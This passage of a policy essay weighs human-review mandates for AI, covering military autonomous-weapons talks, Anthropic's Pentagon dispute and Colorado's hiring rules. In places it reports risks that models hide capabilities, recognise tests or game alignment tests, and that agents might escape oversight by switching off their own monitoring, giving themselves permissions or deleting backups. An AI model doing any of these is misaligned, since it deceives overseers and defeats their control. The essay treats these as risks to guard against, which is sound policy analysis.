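- one reads an accurate summary of SB 947;
- one reads the same summary, plus a statement that the law doesn't affect how companies build or test advanced AI;
- one reads the summary with SB 947 described as a first step toward safety standards for advanced AI;
- one reads about a new state law that has nothing to do with AI.

Everyone would then say whether they support mandatory safety tests for the most capable models, even if the tests delayed new products by six months. Researchers could also ask them to choose between two candidates who differ on this and other issues, and offer to send a message to their state senator. The last two measures would show whether people still care enough to act.

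If the summary alone reduced support for safety tests, but the unrelated law didn't, that would be evidence of false reassurance. If the statement about the law's limits restored support, advocates would know how to avoid the problem. Higher support in the "first step" group than in the group that read nothing would favor sequencing. The researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 6,250 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support from 75% to 70%. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

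SB 947 may be too far removed from advanced AI to reassure anyone about it, so a second version should describe a hypothetical law requiring human approval of major training runs. Such a law would do more for safety than SB 947, but it could also create more false confidence, because voters might assume that the people who approve a run can tell whether the model is safe.

### Safe because the models are limited

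How much harm complacency would do depends on why AI hasn't caused a catastrophe so far. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims that their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

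The review is limited because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and the company had the right to veto publication, although it redacted nothing. Still, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges some of the same weaknesses. Its listed limitations include the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities or recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

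Limited capability is a temporary protection. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary adds that the company's best task-based tests of AI research ability had become too easy to be informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had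 already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

People find it harder to check an AI system's work as the system becomes more capable, so human review would tend to fail just as limited capability stopped keeping systems safe. If a mandate reassured voters in 2027, the harm would come later, when more capable models needed safeguards that nobody had been pressed to build.

### A market for tools

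Supporters can reply that a well-written mandate would increase demand for technical safety. A person can't oversee a system effectively without knowing what it is doing and when it is likely to be wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require transparency, explanations, and information about the system's uncertainty. A company that must show that its oversight is effective would then have to buy or build tools that provide these.

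Car pollution law offers a precedent. In 1970, the US Congress required cuts of about 90% in several pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade, which the cars of the time couldn't achieve. It specified how clean the exhaust must be and left the engineering to the companies. Regulators postponed some of the deadlines, but manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars from the 1975 model year. Similarly, a law that requires reviewers to catch a set share of planted errors creates demand for whatever helps them do it. If the law required only a reviewer, it would create demand for reviewers, and a company could comply using tools that only raise their confidence.

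Kapoor and Narayanan see room for this kind of law. They think known methods of controlling AI agents would have prevented the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but that companies hadn't adopted them. They call for research on better methods, work that turns existing research into usable tools, and organizational changes so that companies use those tools. They expect extra investment in control to help more than extra investment in alignment. Many safety researchers would dispute that, but a performance standard could reward progress in either.

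Such a standard is harder to write for a system that might deceive its overseers. Cotra notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI would try to escape its overseers' control, and that developers' training may only have taught models to do well on alignment tests. A legislature could make approval of larger training runs conditional on a credible measurement, which would give developers a commercial reason to develop one.

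## What has campaigning for human control of weapons achieved?

Since 2013, a coalition of charities and disarmament groups has campaigned to ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. This is the longest-running campaign for human control, and it has had advantages most campaigns lack, including a danger that frightens people, support from famous scientists and sympathy from most governments. By December 2026, many of those governments had adopted its language, but they hadn't agreed on any binding international rule.

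### "Meaningful human control"

Human Rights Watch and other organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. The coalition has more than 250 member groups in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). It opposes weapons that select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data rather than a person's decision. An example is a drone that a soldier sends out to find and destroy any tank in an area, as opposed to one that the soldier steers into a tank.

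In the same month, Article 36, a small British group in the coalition, published a paper calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the phrase for the group in 2016. They wrote that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. In their account, control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, a person who can act in time, and someone accountable for the result.

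The campaigners had therefore thought about oversight theater years before most legislators did. Their phrase also left open how much control was enough, so governments could discuss the question before agreeing on an answer.

AI safety groups joined the campaign early. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In 2017, the institute and the AI researcher Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill politicians and students. The institute brought publicity and scientific authority to a campaign that disarmament groups had started and continued to lead. It's hard to tell whether the institute's work changed any government's position.

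### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that such weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its first major report on killer robots, so the report can hardly have prompted it. The department kept this wording when it revised the directive in January 2023, even though campaigners had spent a decade calling for "control".

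People can exercise judgment long before a weapon fires. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains that the policy requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. Suppose a commander concludes that a valley contains no civilians and releases drones to attack any truck they find there over the next six hours. The commander has exercised judgment, even if a truck full of refugees enters the valley in the fifth hour and a drone attacks it before anyone notices. Under Roff and Moyes's conditions, the commander would also need information that was still accurate and a way to intervene in time.

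"Appropriate" sets no minimum either. US diplomats have reasonably argued that the right level varies with the weapon and the mission. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, so a rule requiring a person to approve every shot would ban a defense that navies have used for decades. But if the required level can fall almost to zero, outsiders will struggle to show that anyone has broken the rule.

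The directive is also only an internal policy, and it doesn't ban any class of weapon. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that President Trump ordered in June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September.

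### Votes in New York, vetoes in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members negotiate limits on particular arms. Campaigners had some reason to choose this forum, because in 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. But the members decide by consensus, and Human Rights Watch names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main countries that have used this rule to block a treaty.

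The campaign and its allies then went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Resolutions on autonomous weapons won 152 votes there in 2023 and 166 in 2024. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, and Stop Killer Robots announced a similar result in October 2026 in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These votes overstate support for a treaty. The 2024 resolution only arranged consultations, because the United States and a few others vigorously opposed negotiations. Stop Killer Robots complained that the 2025 resolution merely encouraged countries to "conduct further exchanges". A government could vote for either resolution without giving up any weapon. Some of the countries that mattered most also withheld their support in 2024. Russia voted against the resolution, and China, India, Israel, Iran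 and Ukraine abstained. The United States voted in favor that year but against in 2025.

In Geneva, a group of government experts, the CCW GGE on LAWS, was drafting the elements of a possible agreement. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the campaigners' one. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a UN transcript.

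The report kept its language on human control but lost much of the detail that would have given it force. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. However, Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Roff and Moyes had treated several of these as conditions for meaningful control.

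Russia and the United States also forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays the same Washington Post investigation. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) adds that the two countries spent about 15 hours in a closed session proposing changes. Each brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up.

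Some governments then said for the record that they thought the remaining words required little. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey's delegate said that "control" and "human judgment" create no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war, and don't require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Turkey could therefore join the consensus without accepting that it had to change anything.

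The experts did make progress on a definition. The chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system is capable of, and that the experts had rejected definitions based on its purpose or main function. So a government couldn't exempt a drone that can attack by itself by saying it built the drone mainly for reconnaissance. The chair also distinguished between giving a weapon a class of targets to search for, which the definition covers, and sending it against a particular formation that soldiers have identified, which the definition apparently doesn't cover.

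### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 70 of the 128 members in favor of negotiations. The campaign used a broader count and found 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

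*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the proposal became weaker. By Thursday evening, delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday night, the countries that wanted a treaty stopped insisting on a binding protocol and offered an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they were still asking to negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30, the members had dropped the prohibitions and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument rather than negotiate one.

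The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 writing a text, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted countries to start negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The agreement commits members to producing a text, but any one of them can still stop that text from becoming law.

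Supporters could leave the forum, as campaigners against landmines did. When the same convention's members failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, and they finished a treaty the next year. The treaty did much to stigmatize landmines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. Its limits became clear in 2025, when Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have similar limits from the start, because the countries with the most advanced programs are the least likely to sign.

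### Why the nuclear promise was easier

At a meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official accounts of the meeting covered this in one sentence. Diplomats in Geneva had by then been discussing human control of conventional weapons for ten years.

The promise required them to give up very little. Leaders rarely want to share the decision to launch with their own generals, let alone with software. A country with missile submarines can also retaliate after absorbing a first strike, so it gains little by letting a machine launch faster. An army that fights with drones has more to gain from autonomy, because a drone that can pick its own target keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link to its operator.

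In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defense act that AI shouldn't compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A stronger bill from 2023, which would have denied funding to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, did not pass.

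Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel don't appear to have made a similar pledge. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law instead calls for an "automatic and immediate" strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. That could just mean that officers have standing orders to fire.

Nuclear-armed countries have also resisted attempts to broaden the promise. A 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command passed its committee vote by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full General Assembly later adopted it by 118 to 9, and the United Nations lists France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those against. Nuclear-armed countries probably opposed it because they don't want other countries to write rules for their arsenals. France's vote doesn't mean that it wants automated launches,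 since it had already promised human control.

The Biden-Xi statement covers only the final decision. It allows AI to interpret satellite warnings, estimate an enemy's intentions and recommend a response to a leader who may have ten minutes to choose. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were coming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, and later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. A modern system might present its mistake with a confidence score and a plausible explanation, and doctors have accepted wrong advice from such systems even with far more than ten minutes to decide. The 2022 commitment does cover actions that inform the decision, but China hasn't joined it, and "human involvement" in a warning system could mean an officer who forwards the machine's assessment.

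### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to impose limits of its own. Its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, barred using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He objected that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, but he did not call for a permanent ban and wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense. Earlier that day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written that the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate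 how it makes operational decisions. The two sides' stated positions on autonomous weapons were close, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could hold the government to its position.

About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

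OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company lists directing autonomous weapons among its red lines. The contract language it published forbids the Pentagon from using the company's AI to direct such weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But no law requires human control of autonomous weapons in general, and the department's policy calls for appropriate human judgment rather than human control.

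OpenAI gives two reasons to think its limits are stronger than they look. First, the contract refers to the policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later, weaker directive shouldn't loosen it. Second, the models run only in the cloud, under the supervision of OpenAI staff, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would probably need a model on board. The second safeguard is better because it doesn't depend on how anyone reads "requires". But it wouldn't stop a cloud model from choosing targets for a person to approve.

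A company that refuses to supply a weapon mostly changes who supplies it. In 2018, for example, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract lapse, and the data company Palantir became the main supplier of what grew into the Maven Smart System. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

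### A target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, the day after Anthropic's deadline. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven uses satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence to suggest targets and help match them with weapons. People then approve the strikes. Maven reportedly still ran on Claude, which the military had not yet replaced. InternetUA, citing the Washington Post, reports that the military used Claude to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day.

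A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could still have spent longer than that on each target, since many people can work at once and planners had probably chosen some targets weeks earlier. With 20 reviewers on duty around the clock, each target could have had 29 minutes of one person's attention.

Still, the military buys such systems to work faster with fewer people. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco found that an Army unit using Maven could match the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with about 20 people instead of roughly 2,000. The unit's goal was to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

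One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the error to outdated target data. The building had once belonged to a neighboring naval base. Later press accounts, also citing US officials, blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. As of November 26, the Pentagon hadn't published its findings.

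These accounts are compatible. An old database could have contained the mistake, software could have passed it on, and an officer could have approved the strike without looking at a recent image. The public evidence doesn't establish that AI selected the school, but it does suggest that human approval was not enough to prevent the error. A person who checks a target against the same outdated file it came from won't catch the mistake.

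### Would human control have helped?

Militaries made this kind of mistake long before they used AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because intelligence officers had relied on outdated maps. Soldiers also kill civilians out of fear, anger or obedience. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than people. If he is right, requiring human control could lead to more deaths.

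Human approval can become a formality in war, as it does in insurance offices. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender marked as a militant in Gaza, mainly to confirm the target was male. They knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examine each target independently.

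Campaigners answer that none of this is meaningful human control. An officer with 20 seconds and no independent information doesn't meet Roff and Moyes's conditions for it. Campaigners also don't rely on human control alone. Human Rights Watch notes that most supporters of a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however well someone supervises them, and to regulate the rest. Campaigners add that a court can try a commander but not a machine.

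This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners want a person to press a button. It helps less with the Minab strike, because the treaty they seek covers weapons that select and engage targets *without* human intervention. If an officer approved the strike on the school, Maven falls outside that definition. The closest the Geneva text came to addressing the problem was a requirement to review AI-selected targets, which Russia and the United States had removed in September and which would have applied only within the text's scope. Anthropic's red line didn't cover the strike either, because the company, like the campaigners, objected to removing the human, and the military had kept a human involved.

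### Norms, law and practice

The campaign's clearest success is that governments now feel obliged to talk about human control, which nobody had to do in 2012. The experts' report of September 2026 contains the phrase "human control", even though it needed the agreement of Russia and the United States. The Pentagon and OpenAI have both said publicly that they didn't want AI to run weapons without people. But a norm this loosely worded restrains a government only when other governments, voters or its own officers notice a breach and object, and most of the people who could notice are inside the armed forces.

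The campaign has not won an international ban or a binding definition of sufficient control. There have been small legal gains in the United States, though it's unclear how much the campaign contributed to them. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report changes to its directive on autonomous weapons within 30 days and, through 2029, to report regularly on which of these weapons it approves and deploys. These requirements should make it harder for the Pentagon to weaken the directive unnoticed, and they were much easier to obtain than a treaty because Russia could not block them.

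The effect on armies is the hardest to judge. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used, but the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as "already a reality" and spreading fast. The campaign may have delayed some weapons, though unreliable technology would have delayed them too. Jamming in Ukraine has since given both sides a strong reason to let drones finish an attack alone, and no government there has waited for the Geneva talks to decide whether to allow this.

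## Which mandates are worth campaigning for, and what do they compete with?

Campaigners for human control of weapons took on decisions that armies make quickly, often and in secret. Other decisions suit a human-in-the-loop mandate much better. A proposal is more promising the more of these six tests it passes:

- The decisions are few, so society can afford to review each one carefully.
- There is time for a review before the delay does harm.
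- A reviewer can judge the decision, preferably by checking evidence instead of making a rival forecast.
- The activity can't easily move to a place, company or legal category that the law doesn't cover.
- Outsiders can check compliance, including whether the reviewer did any real work.
- Failure would be grave enough to justify the cost of the review and of the good decisions it wrongly stops.

The table applies the tests to five kinds of decision. The ratings are judgments, and a well-written law could improve some of them.

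| Test | Nuclear launch | Starting a much stronger training run | Each action of an AI agent | Medical decisions | Hiring or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few decisions | Yes. The last was in 1945. | Yes, perhaps a few dozen a year. | No. One company's agents make over a billion a month. | No | No |
| Time to review | Very little. A leader may have ten minutes. | Yes. Weeks are affordable. | No | Usually, except in emergencies | Yes |
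| A reviewer can judge | Partly. A leader can refuse to fire but can't personally check the warning. | Partly. Reviewers can check safeguards, but can't be sure how the new model will behave. | Poorly. Most testers approved a dangerous command. | It varies, even between kinds of scan. | It varies. Documents are easier to check than forecasts. |
| Hard to move | Yes | No. The next data center can go abroad. | No | Mostly, because the patient is local. | Mostly, because the job or benefit is local. |
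| Compliance is checkable | At home, but hardly by rivals | Mostly. There are few sites and few reviewers. | Only on paper. Logs record approvals, not attention. | Partly, from hospital records | With difficulty. There are too many employers. |
| Grave if it fails | Yes, for millions of people | Possibly, for everyone | Rarely, but a few actions are dangerous. | For the patient | For the applicant |
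| Most suitable rule | A ban on delegating the decision | Approval by outsiders before the run starts | Approval for a short list of dangerous actions | A right to a human | A right to a human |

A bad result on one test can cancel good results on the others, so these ratings shouldn't be added up. Suppose careful reviewers would catch 30% of dangerous proposals, half of companies let their reviewers be careful, and 80% of the activity stays where the law applies. The mandate then stops only 12% of the dangerous proposals (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8). Advocates would gain more by getting the other half of companies to comply than by bringing back the 20% of activity that left.

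A mandate for human control of nuclear launch does well on most of the tests, but several governments have already promised that control. A campaign could still turn those promises into law and extend them to the systems that warn of an attack.

### Approving a training run

Before a new model is trained, reviewers can inspect the developer's plan for it, its predecessor, and the monitoring that is supposed to catch bad behavior during training and internal use. They can then refuse permission, or grant it on conditions such as a second review halfway through training.

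This kind of review needs few people. If five developers each requested approval four times a year, and ten reviewers each spent eight weeks on every request, the work would take 1,600 weeks a year, or about 35 full-time reviewers. The main drawback would be that developers have to wait and users receive any benefits later.

Defining which runs need approval is harder. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but soon becomes outdated. For example, Anthropic's 2026 testing proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that computing threshold. Testing that many models may be manageable, but an approval rule would probably need a higher threshold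 that rises over time.

A developer could also build a much stronger model without a much larger training run, by letting AI systems find better training methods. There may be no single moment when a person could approve that change. Claude's share of the research Anthropic measured rose to 26% over several months, without anyone having to decide to pass a particular threshold. A law could therefore require companies to get new approval every few months for the AI research they want to automate, in addition to approval for large training runs.

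### Fewer reviews, with more time for each

Requiring a person to approve every action of an AI agent would fail most of the tests, but requiring approval for only a few actions might not. Lawmakers could require it before an agent switches off its own monitoring, gives itself new permissions or deletes backups. These actions should be rare enough that a person would take each request seriously, and an inspector could search the logs for any that went ahead without approval. The list would have to describe effects instead of commands, because an agent can delete a backup with many different commands. An automated check would still have to look for harmful actions that aren't on the list.

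For medical, hiring and benefits decisions, a right to appeal to a human saves effort because reviewers see only the cases that people contest. If 5% of people appeal, reviewers who would have spent three minutes on every case can spend an hour on each appeal. The applicant can also supply facts the system never had. However, many people with a good case won't appeal, and people have no reason to appeal a mistake in their own favor. An agency would need to check a random sample of uncontested cases to find those errors.

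Such rights may be worth having for patients and workers. But they do very little to prevent an AI catastrophe, so AI safety advocates would need another reason to spend money on them, such as gaining allies.

### Regulating more than the reviewer

When policymakers notice that a machine is bad at something, they often add a person without asking whether the two will work well together. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The three law professors write that they have "starkly different" assumptions about how useful human and algorithmic decisions are, but they agree that lawmakers should regulate the whole human-machine system.

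The right mandate depends on what the human is for. A person may be there to correct errors, protect the dignity of those affected, slow the system down, or keep a job, which Crootof and colleagues call a "warm body" role. If the aim is to slow AI development, the reviewer doesn't have to be better than the machine at anything, but the machine must wait for the review. A reviewer who causes delay but misses errors is useless if the aim is to catch them.

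Railroads have been cited as an example of successful regulation, and US law covers the worker, the working conditions and the machine. It requires a qualified person at the controls of a train and limits how long crews can work without rest. After a distracted engineer ran a red signal in Los Angeles in 2008 and 25 people died, Congress also required automatic braking systems on many main lines.

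AI laws could do the same. A legislature that requires human approval of agents' most dangerous actions could also require an automated check, limit how many requests a reviewer handles in a day, and make companies report near misses. Such a law would take longer to write than "a human must approve" and give companies more clauses to fight over.

### Colorado's burden of proof

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act shows how a law can make a pretend review less useful to an employer. The act, which is the 2026 replacement for the state's original AI Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies when a tool "materially influences" an important decision, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Anyone turned down is entitled to an explanation and can ask for a human review. An employer could avoid these duties by insisting that its recruiter made the decision and the AI score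 hardly mattered.

The state's Attorney General adopted rules on November 19 that make this harder. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the text. If an AI tool ranks, scores or recommends a candidate and the employer looks at the output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently analyzed substantial other information and had the authority, expertise and "time reasonably necessary" to do so.

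The rules include the example of a hiring manager who sees each candidate's score but also studies work samples and conducts interviews. The state still presumes that the score mattered, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without any such review can't rebut the presumption.

This reverses the incentive that Article 22 of the EU's data protection law created. In Colorado, an employer who adds a reviewer with no real role still owes the applicant an explanation and the chance of a proper review. California's new privacy rules, which start on the same day, also define human involvement by what the person does. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.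 But California's rules cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado also covers tools that assist it.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of an output too minor to count. The first required its effect to be trivial, while the second required only that it fall short of being a "substantial factor", which would have exempted more employers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* backed the second. The evidence an employer can now offer seems to draw on both definitions.

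Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the full rules, also sets standards for the review that a rejected applicant can request. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must be someone who didn't make the original decision and doesn't work under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer, and the employer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The employer must also record the reviewer's training, the evidence available, the times of the review and the written reasons for the result. AI may not assist in the review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules include this restriction too.

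California's SB 947 requires none of these records, but the August draft has gaps too. The right to a review applies only where a review is "commercially reasonable", though the employer has to prove that it isn't. In one example, a shopper who has been refused a store credit card asks for a review. The reviewer has to confirm only that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold. This reviewer is like the human resources employee who checks only that a warehouse worker's packing figures were correct.

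The rules also treat disagreement with the AI as evidence of independent judgment, so a company could improve its record by overriding a few recommendations at random.

It will take time to see whether the rules work. Staney notes that the rules weren't yet final in early December, that companies get 60 days to fix violations, and that only the Attorney General can enforce the law. A court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on xAI's challenge.

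### Testing reviewers and protecting them

Colorado's evidence rules cover how a review was carried out. Planting errors, such as fictional applicants with known mistakes in their files, would test how well reviewers catch mistakes. If they caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably lie between about 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to distinguish a working process from a formality. The law should require the company to remove the planted cases before they affect a real person.

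Training runs come up for approval too rarely for a test with 100 planted errors. A regulator could instead run a few exercises a year in which reviewers examine a realistic application where specialists have hidden a serious flaw. The exercises wouldn't measure reliably how often reviewers catch flaws, but they could expose a team that never asks for the underlying data.

A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but a reviewer can evade it by leaving a file open without reading it. A caseload limit is harder to evade. If nobody may decide more than 20 cases in an eight-hour day, reviewers can spend 24 minutes on each case and gain nothing by rushing. Colorado's phrase "time reasonably necessary" can fit both simple and difficult cases, but it leaves the amount of time open to dispute. Lawmakers could combine this general standard with a caseload limit for the most common decisions.

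Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without risking their jobs. For a major training run, they should work for someone other than the developer, receive no bonus tied to the launch date, and have a way to report pressure. The law should also specify what happens if they don't finish on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal to require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline, so the rule would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish the tests in time.

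That deadline lets reviewers object to a model but doesn't require their approval. If advocates want humans in the loop, the law has to keep the model on hold until someone approves it. Developers would reasonably worry that an understaffed agency could block them by doing nothing, so the law should also fund enough reviewers and let developers appeal to a court over unreasonable delays.

### Rival demands

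An advocacy group that wins a mandate in a statute still has to defend it while officials write the rules. In Colorado, the public had 11 weeks to comment. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the state had published no estimate of the costs and asked for at least a year's delay. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. AI safety advocates who do this work have less time to campaign for other policies.

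One alternative is to make organizations justify their use of AI in advance. Green proposes this for government algorithms under the name "institutional oversight". An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. The agency shouldn't use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a human reviewer.

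Lawmakers could apply the same principle to advanced AI by requiring a developer to show that its safeguards work before it trains or uses a more powerful model. The developer would then have to defend its whole plan, not just appoint someone to approve it. But public review would be difficult, because the most useful evidence may contain trade secrets or help rivals build dangerous systems. An independent body with access to all the evidence would have to review it instead.

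*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important than having a human in the loop. Britain already holds named bank executives responsible for parts of the business. In 2023, regulators fined a former chief information officer of TSB bank more than £81,000 over a failed computer migration that disrupted services for many customers.

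This puts pressure on someone who controls the budget, whereas under a sign-off rule a junior reviewer may take the blame. It also lets a company replace human review with an automated check if the check works better. But accountability comes after the harm, so it is much weaker against a disaster that can't be reversed. An executive who expects enormous profits may accept the risk of a fine, and nobody could pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause.

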